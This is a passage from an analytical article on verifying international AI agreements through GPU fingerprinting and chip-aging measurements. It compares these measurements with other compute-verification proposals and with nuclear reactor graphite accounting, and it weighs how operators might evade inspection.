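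But nobody had tried to find a matching board. If the median speeds of spare boards were spread evenly over a range of 20%, about one in a hundred would fall within 0.1% of the missing board's. An operator with thousands of spares could find several. Matching all 100 oscillators would be far harder, because each chip has its own pattern of faster and slower places. An inspector should therefore compare the whole pattern rather than only the median.

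Tee and Happel found a way to fingerprint GPUs with software alone, so the method could work on accelerators already in service. The program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly between GPUs, and the sequence of results serves as the fingerprint. A random number from the inspector, called a seed, changes the timing of the race, so the operator can't replay an old result.

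Researchers tested 24 Nvidia H200s, with ten runs on each GPU for each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the stored record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100%.

The result is promising, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for paired runs extends down to 98.5%, which would mean 60 mistakes among 4,000 accelerators. Finding the closest match among thousands of GPUs is also harder than among 24. An inspector who knows which GPU should be in a slot needs only one comparison, but has to decide how close a match must be.

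The operator might also pass the inspector's seed to the real GPU in another building and send back its answer. Tee and Happel's scheme works remotely, so it guards against this by requiring an answer sooner than a relay could deliver it. An inspector on site could instead disconnect the machine from the network before the test.

In *Cloning the Unclonable*, Cook, Thompson and colleagues used deliberate aging to make one FPGA's ring-oscillator fingerprint identical to another's. The forgery is detectable, because the targeted oscillators stood out from their neighbors 13 to 18 times as much as before. In a companion experiment, the process slowed the chip by 3% to 8%, depending on location. The XFEL's FPGAs took years to slow that much, so a forged chip passed off as nearly new would look far too old. The same forgery should be harder on an accelerator, because its circuits, unlike an FPGA's,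 are fixed.

### When the fingerprint ages too

Ordinary use also changes fingerprints. Many fingerprint circuits compare pairs of oscillators and record which one in each pair is faster. If the two run at almost the same speed, uneven aging can reverse their order and flip that part of the fingerprint. Designers can reduce this by comparing only oscillators whose speeds differ a lot, such as the fastest and slowest in each group of eight. They can also accept a few mismatches, but that makes it easier for a substitute chip to pass.

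Nobody knows how quickly the GPU fingerprints will drift. Tee and Happel have not tested whether the fingerprints survive months of use, transport, a restart or a change in temperature. They developed the program largely by trial and error because the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary, so theory is little help in predicting the drift. The order in which the processing units finish the race may stay much the same if they all slow by the same proportion, but it may change if the busiest or hottest units slow more.

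An inspector could record a new fingerprint at every visit, so each would need to stay valid for only a few months. The XFEL measurements suggest that this would work for ring oscillators, since the difference between the two boards was more than 200 times the usual drift in six months. But if a substitute chip passed once, its fingerprint would become the official record. The inspector should therefore also keep the original fingerprint and check that the changes since then look like gradual aging.

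Heating could make a genuine chip fail its fingerprint check, because it changes the speed of the oscillators that produce the fingerprint. A fingerprint reinforced with heavy HCI damage should survive heating better, because the imec team could remove little of that damage. The odometer's reference oscillators are another good source of a fingerprint because they hardly age. If their pattern still matched the factory's record, the inspector would know that this was the right chip and that nobody had aged its reference oscillators.

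## Using aging as evidence under an AI agreement

Chip aging can serve as evidence under an AI agreement only if the agreement provides for someone to measure it. No published proposal for verifying such agreements seems to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms, but not chip aging. It mentions ring oscillators only as sources of random numbers for chips that need a cryptographic license to run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight earlier proposals into categories, none of which covers aging.

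### What the proposals use instead

Most proposals rely on records to determine past use. Under Shavit's scheme, an inspector checks a chip's serial number, reads its log of memory snapshots and looks for signs of tampering. The operator also has to account for those snapshots with a transcript of each training run, including the data and settings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) likewise relies on activity logs in the chips and records of large training runs.

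*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors re-run some of the declared work to check it. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, none of which uses chip wear. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which can uncover past use even if nobody installed equipment beforehand. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and running confidential checks in a separate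 data center that both sides have verified.

A secure counter on the chip would record its use most directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists secure meters and counters that can only go up among the components such mechanisms might need. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

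Live monitoring may arrive sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current for 23.4 hours while it idled, trained models and ran finished ones (inference). A detector fitted only to the permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. But if an operator secretly trains while the inspector records the permitted work, the detector can miss later training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detect training in simulated power readings from a whole data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the traffic between a data center and the outside world.

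These monitors collect evidence only while they are running. Chips wear even when no monitor is recording, so if they contained a suitable sensor, their wear could help fill a gap in the record after a meter failed or inspectors lost access.

### Chips declared unused

A declaration that a chip has never run is the easiest to check, because almost any wear contradicts it. Bias temperature instability (BTI) is useful for checking the power-off rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because it causes wear even in a chip that is powered on but idle, which the rule also forbids.

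The following table shows how much secret use would slow a ring oscillator that normally slows by 2% in its first 24 months. It assumes the BTI law with n = 0.16 and ignores recovery:

| Wear before the secret use | 3 days | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 1.20% | 1.43% |
| Burn-in equivalent to 3 months of use | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| 24 months of use | 0.001% | 0.013% | 0.038% |

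On a new ring, even three days of use should be easy to detect. If recovery removed 90% of the slowdown, as it did in the Minnesota group's half-hour test, the remaining 0.08% would still be four times the smallest change their 2008 odometer could detect. The second row shows why the factory should keep the ring off during burn-in.

The test may be too sensitive, because one hour of acceptance testing at the data center would slow a new ring by 0.42%, half as much as three days of use. The inspector could take the baseline after that hour, and three days of secret use would still slow the ring by another 0.41%.

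A chip that ran for two years and was then declared off since the last inspection is harder to check, because three months of secret use adds only 0.038%. But the inspector doesn't have to predict any wear from declared use, since there was none. The reading should stay level or fall slightly as the chip's ring recovers further, and should rise only if the chip ran. As with the IBM servers, averaging enough readings at each visit should make that rise detectable. The operator could still hide the use by heating the chip or swapping it, so a reading that shows no rise is only as trustworthy as the safeguards against both.

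### How many chips to test

An inspector doesn't need to test every chip. If the operator misused a fraction f of its chips, and the inspector tests k chips chosen at random, the chance of testing at least one misused chip is

1 − (1 − f)^k

To have a 95% chance of testing at least one misused chip, an inspector who picks chips at random has to test 11 if the operator misused a quarter of the fleet, 29 if it misused a tenth, and 299 if it misused one in a hundred. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the fleet, though a small fleet needs fewer tests.

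Shavit uses a similar formula but reduces f to allow for misused chips that happen to have logged nothing. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in a training run would have logged at least one within 30 days. Shavit estimates that catching any run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

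Those figures apply to wear testing only if the test rarely makes mistakes. If it detects a misused chip with probability d, then f × d replaces f in the formula. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, testing 299 chips that were not misused gives a 26% chance of flagging at least one. An agreement would therefore have to specify a follow-up, such as a second test at a neutral site, before anybody treats one flagged chip as a violation.

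An operator might try to hide secret work by spreading it across more chips, for example by using all 4,000 of its chips for about three weeks instead of 1,000 of them for three months. On new chips, this would make the work easier to detect. Each ring would slow by 1.15% instead of 1.43%, which is still obvious, and every chip in the inspector's sample would show the wear. On chips with two years of use, spreading the work would cut the extra slowdown from 0.038% to 0.01%, which might well be too small to detect.

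### Chips declared lightly used

Suppose an operator admits that its accelerators had power for two years but says they were mostly idle. The inspector can't check this claim by measuring BTI, and needs an HCI ring that switches only when the neighboring arithmetic units do. No accelerator is publicly known to contain one.

With such a ring, an inspector could detect a large lie. If the operator declared 20% utilization but the true figure was 80%, the transistors would have switched four times as often as declared. With an HCI exponent of 0.4, the damage would be 74% greater than expected from the declaration. Subtracting one ring's wear from another's can introduce a 20% error, but most of that discrepancy would remain. If the operator declared 70% and the true figure was 80%, the damage would be only about 5% greater, and the inspector would probably miss it.

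If the operator blamed the extra damage on a high supply voltage, a BTI reading would help to test that excuse.

Even a correct utilization figure would not show whether chips had been used for heavy inference or a forbidden training run. Kimpson's current sensor can distinguish the two, but only while it is attached.

### Three hidden months among 24

The hardest case is a chip with a lot of declared use and a little undeclared use. Suppose an operator has had an accelerator for 30 months and says it ran for 24 of them, but it actually ran for 27, including three months of secret training. The inspector has only a factory baseline and a reading at the end of the 30 months.

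With n = 0.16, going from 24 months to 27 multiplies the shift by (27 ÷ 24)^0.16, or 1.019. If the ring had slowed by 2.000% after 24 months, it would have slowed by 2.038% after 27. The inspector therefore has to detect a frequency difference of about 0.04%.

A good odometer could resolve that difference. The Minnesota designs have resolutions of 0.01% to 0.02% if the reference ring runs close enough to the speed of the aged one, so the difference is two to four times the smallest step. On a chip that ages more slowly, the difference could be too small to resolve. The 16-nanometer FPGA that Sobas and Marc kept at room temperature would slow by only about 0.24% in two years, and three more months would add about 0.007%.

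The larger problem is knowing what the reading should have been after 24 months of compliant use. For a chip at about 60°C, a temperature one to two degrees higher than the inspector assumed would also increase the shift by 1.9%. So would an extra three to five millivolts on a 0.9-volt supply, given the usual range of voltage exponents. The two IBM servers differed by far more than that. An operator could hide the run without falsifying its temperature records, since a two-degree error in an untampered sensor could account for the extra shift.

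A prohibited training run could also take much less than three months. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations. At the speed Shavit gives for an H100, 4,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about three days. If the chips were two years old, three days of use would slow their rings by about 0.001%, far too little to distinguish from the effect of a small error in the temperature.

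More frequent inspections would help more than a better odometer. If inspectors had taken readings at the start and end of the supposedly idle period, they would have expected no change between them.

### What a large fleet can and cannot fix

Individual chips age at different rates even under identical conditions. Suppose their shifts have a standard deviation of 5% of the average. An extra 1.9% on one chip would be too small to distinguish from this normal variation. An inspector who flagged any chip more than three standard deviations above the average would catch a misused chip 0.4% of the time and wrongly flag a properly used one 0.1% of the time, so randomly sampling chips to find individual misused ones would be almost useless.

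Averaging over the fleet fixes this problem. If the variation between chips is independent, the error in the average of N chips is 5% ÷ √N, which is 0.08% for 4,000 chips. The extra 1.9% would then be more than 20 times the random error if the operator used all of the chips for the secret run.

Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every chip shares. If the cooling water was two degrees warmer than the records show, all 4,000 chips aged faster. The same goes for a voltage setting that the whole fleet uses, or an aging model with the wrong exponent. If σ is the random variation between chips and s is the shared error, the total error in the average is

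√(σ² ÷ N + s²)

With a σ of 5% and an s of 3%, the total error is 5.8% for one chip, 3.04% for 100 chips and 3.00% for 4,000. A shift measured 3% too high makes 24 months look like 29. Across 4,000 H100s, the extra five months come to about 600,000 chip-days. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 10^25 operations takes 115,000 H100-days, so five such runs could go unnoticed within that error. Wear would therefore be a poor check on the total in compute accounting, because a small percentage of the chip-hours can be enough for a violation.

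Comparing chips within the fleet can cancel some of the shared error. If the operator ran the secret work on 1,000 chips and left the other 3,000 off, the first group would have 1.9% more wear than expected from its declared hours, and the second would not. The random error in that comparison is only about 0.2%. However, one group's racks may have been a degree or two warmer than the other's, and an operator who expected the comparison could spread the work evenly across all the chips.

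Inspectors could also create their own comparison group by placing a few sealed accelerators in the same racks, on the same cooling loop, and controlling exactly how long those chips run. Any error in the aging model or the coolant temperature would then affect both groups. The sealed chips would need the same voltage and a similar workload. Nobody has tried this with accelerators.

### What would have to be in place

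The chip needs at least one sensor, and preferably several: a BTI ring to measure power-on time, a ring that switches with the arithmetic units to measure utilization, and spare rings that stay disconnected until an inspection. The circuits are small, but a chipmaker has to include them in the design. If the estimate Ansari cites for how long other on-chip mechanisms would take to develop and spread also applied to these circuits, most accelerators would not have them for five and a half to eight years.

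Both sides would have to trust the factory's baseline, which gives the manufacturer a lot of power. Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe problem for any security feature built into a chip, and a government would have good reason to doubt a baseline from a rival's chipmaker. Inspectors from both sides could check the baseline by measuring a random sample of chips at the factory.

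To match each chip to its baseline, the inspector would want a physical fingerprint like Tee and Happel's as well as a serial number.

To interpret readings, both sides would also have to agree in advance on an aging law and its constants, an allowance for recovery and a threshold for an alarm. They could derive these by jointly aging chips of each model under known conditions. Scher and colleagues cite START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a useful precedent. It required each side to share almost all the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. An AI agreement could similarly require manufacturers to hand over their aging data.

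Finally, the inspector needs to take the reading without going through the operator's software, which could return any number. Shavit suggests removing sensitive parts such as storage from servers and moving the servers to a neutral site, as an alternative to inspecting them in the data center. A neutral site would suit wear measurements particularly well because inspectors could control each chip's resting time, temperature and supply voltage.

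### Accelerators already in service

Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. The number in use is now far larger. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

For chips without a known aging monitor, the best option may be the clock-speed test that Lanzieri and colleagues developed for microcontrollers. The test requires an adjustable clock, storage for the results, and a timer that detects when the chip has stopped responding. Servers already have the storage and the timer.

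If accelerators were as sensitive to temperature as those microcontrollers, a temperature error of a fifth of a degree during the test would affect the result as much as the slowdown from three months of hidden use. Inspectors could record a baseline when a country joins the agreement, but by then many chips would be past the period when they age fastest.

For these chips, external devices look more practical. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the tamper-evident seals that nuclear inspectors use. A seal on a rack's power connection would show whether anyone had reconnected it. Baker and colleagues say some network taps and power sensors could be added to existing chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and would not require inspectors to examine the silicon closely.

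### What a reading gives away

Operators have lawful reasons to keep wear readings private. The power-on time and utilization of a company's chips reveal how much demand it has and how much capacity it is wasting. In a military data center, a sudden increase in wear might show when a project began. O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that hardware reports could expose trade secrets.

An ordinary odometer should not reveal a model or its training data, because its rings carry none of that information. Other wear measurements could expose more. A map of wear across the chip might show which arithmetic units an operator used most, and memory that held the same values for a long time can retain traces of them. The agreement should therefore limit inspectors to specific sensors rather than give them general access to the chip.

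The agreement could also limit what inspectors learn from the measurements. An inspector checking that a chip never ran needs only a pass or fail result, and a fleet average can be reported without revealing the readings of individual chips. A device that both sides had examined could do the calculation on site and release only the answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a similar rule for live monitoring, under which confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form.

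### Why the method works better in reactors

Nuclear inspectors can already estimate past activity from physical changes in equipment. Some reactors contain graphite blocks, which slow neutrons to keep the nuclear reaction going. Operators regularly replace the fuel, but the blocks stay in place for the reactor's whole life, so the graphite isotope ratio method can use the blocks to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has produced in total.

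*A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) explains how the method works. Graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Neutrons gradually change the proportions of these elements' isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. An inspector drills out small samples, measures the proportions and calculates how many neutrons passed through each spot. That number is proportional to the number of fissions in the fuel, so the inspector can use a reactor model to calculate the amount of plutonium.

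Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the method at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales, without knowing how much plutonium the operator had declared. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the team took 90 samples and estimated a total of 3.63 metric tons, with a calculated standard error of 5.2%. The estimate was within 0.3% of the operator's figure, though a single result that close may be partly luck. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) gives the method's error as 1% to 5%.

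Past use is much easier to measure in a reactor's graphite than in a chip. Every reactor starts with the same natural isotope ratios, so inspectors don't need a recorded baseline. The method uses stable or very long-lived isotopes, so the evidence doesn't fade after the reactor shuts down. Gesh notes that only neutrons can change the ratios. An operator therefore couldn't erase the record by heating the graphite. Inspectors can also choose an element that suits the reactor's history, such as boron for light use and titanium for heavy use, whereas BTI always slows as a chip ages.

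Temperature errors also matter far less for graphite than for chips. Wood and colleagues calculate that an error of 100°C in the graphite's temperature changes the plutonium estimate by 2.6%. For a chip at 60°C, an error of 1°C changes the estimated time by about 7% to 13%.

Averaging over many reactors, like averaging over many chips, reduces error less when the individual errors are correlated. Wood and colleagues calculate that if the estimates for Russia's 13 plutonium production reactors each had an independent error of 5%, the error in the total would be about 1.4%. They concede that the errors would not be completely independent, because the reactors have similar designs and scientists would measure them by similar methods.

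Wood and colleagues also recommended that Russian scientists test the method on one of their own reactors before anyone applied it to weapons plutonium. Researchers could likewise first test chip aging blind on retired GPUs, with the operator's logs sealed until they had given their estimates. Even if chip aging could match the accuracy of the graphite method, that might not be accurate enough. An error of 5% in 24 months is about five weeks, in which 4,000 H100s at full speed could do 12 times as many operations as the draft treaty allows in one training run.

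In *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, Jung and Göttsche (2022) found that gaps in a reactor's operating history and uncertain nuclear data can significantly affect the estimate of how much plutonium it produced, which may make the estimate hard to compare with a state's declaration. They recommend reporting a range with a stated confidence level instead of an average and a standard deviation. For an accelerator fleet with 24 months of use and a shared error of 3% in the shift, a 95% range would run from about 16 to 35 months.
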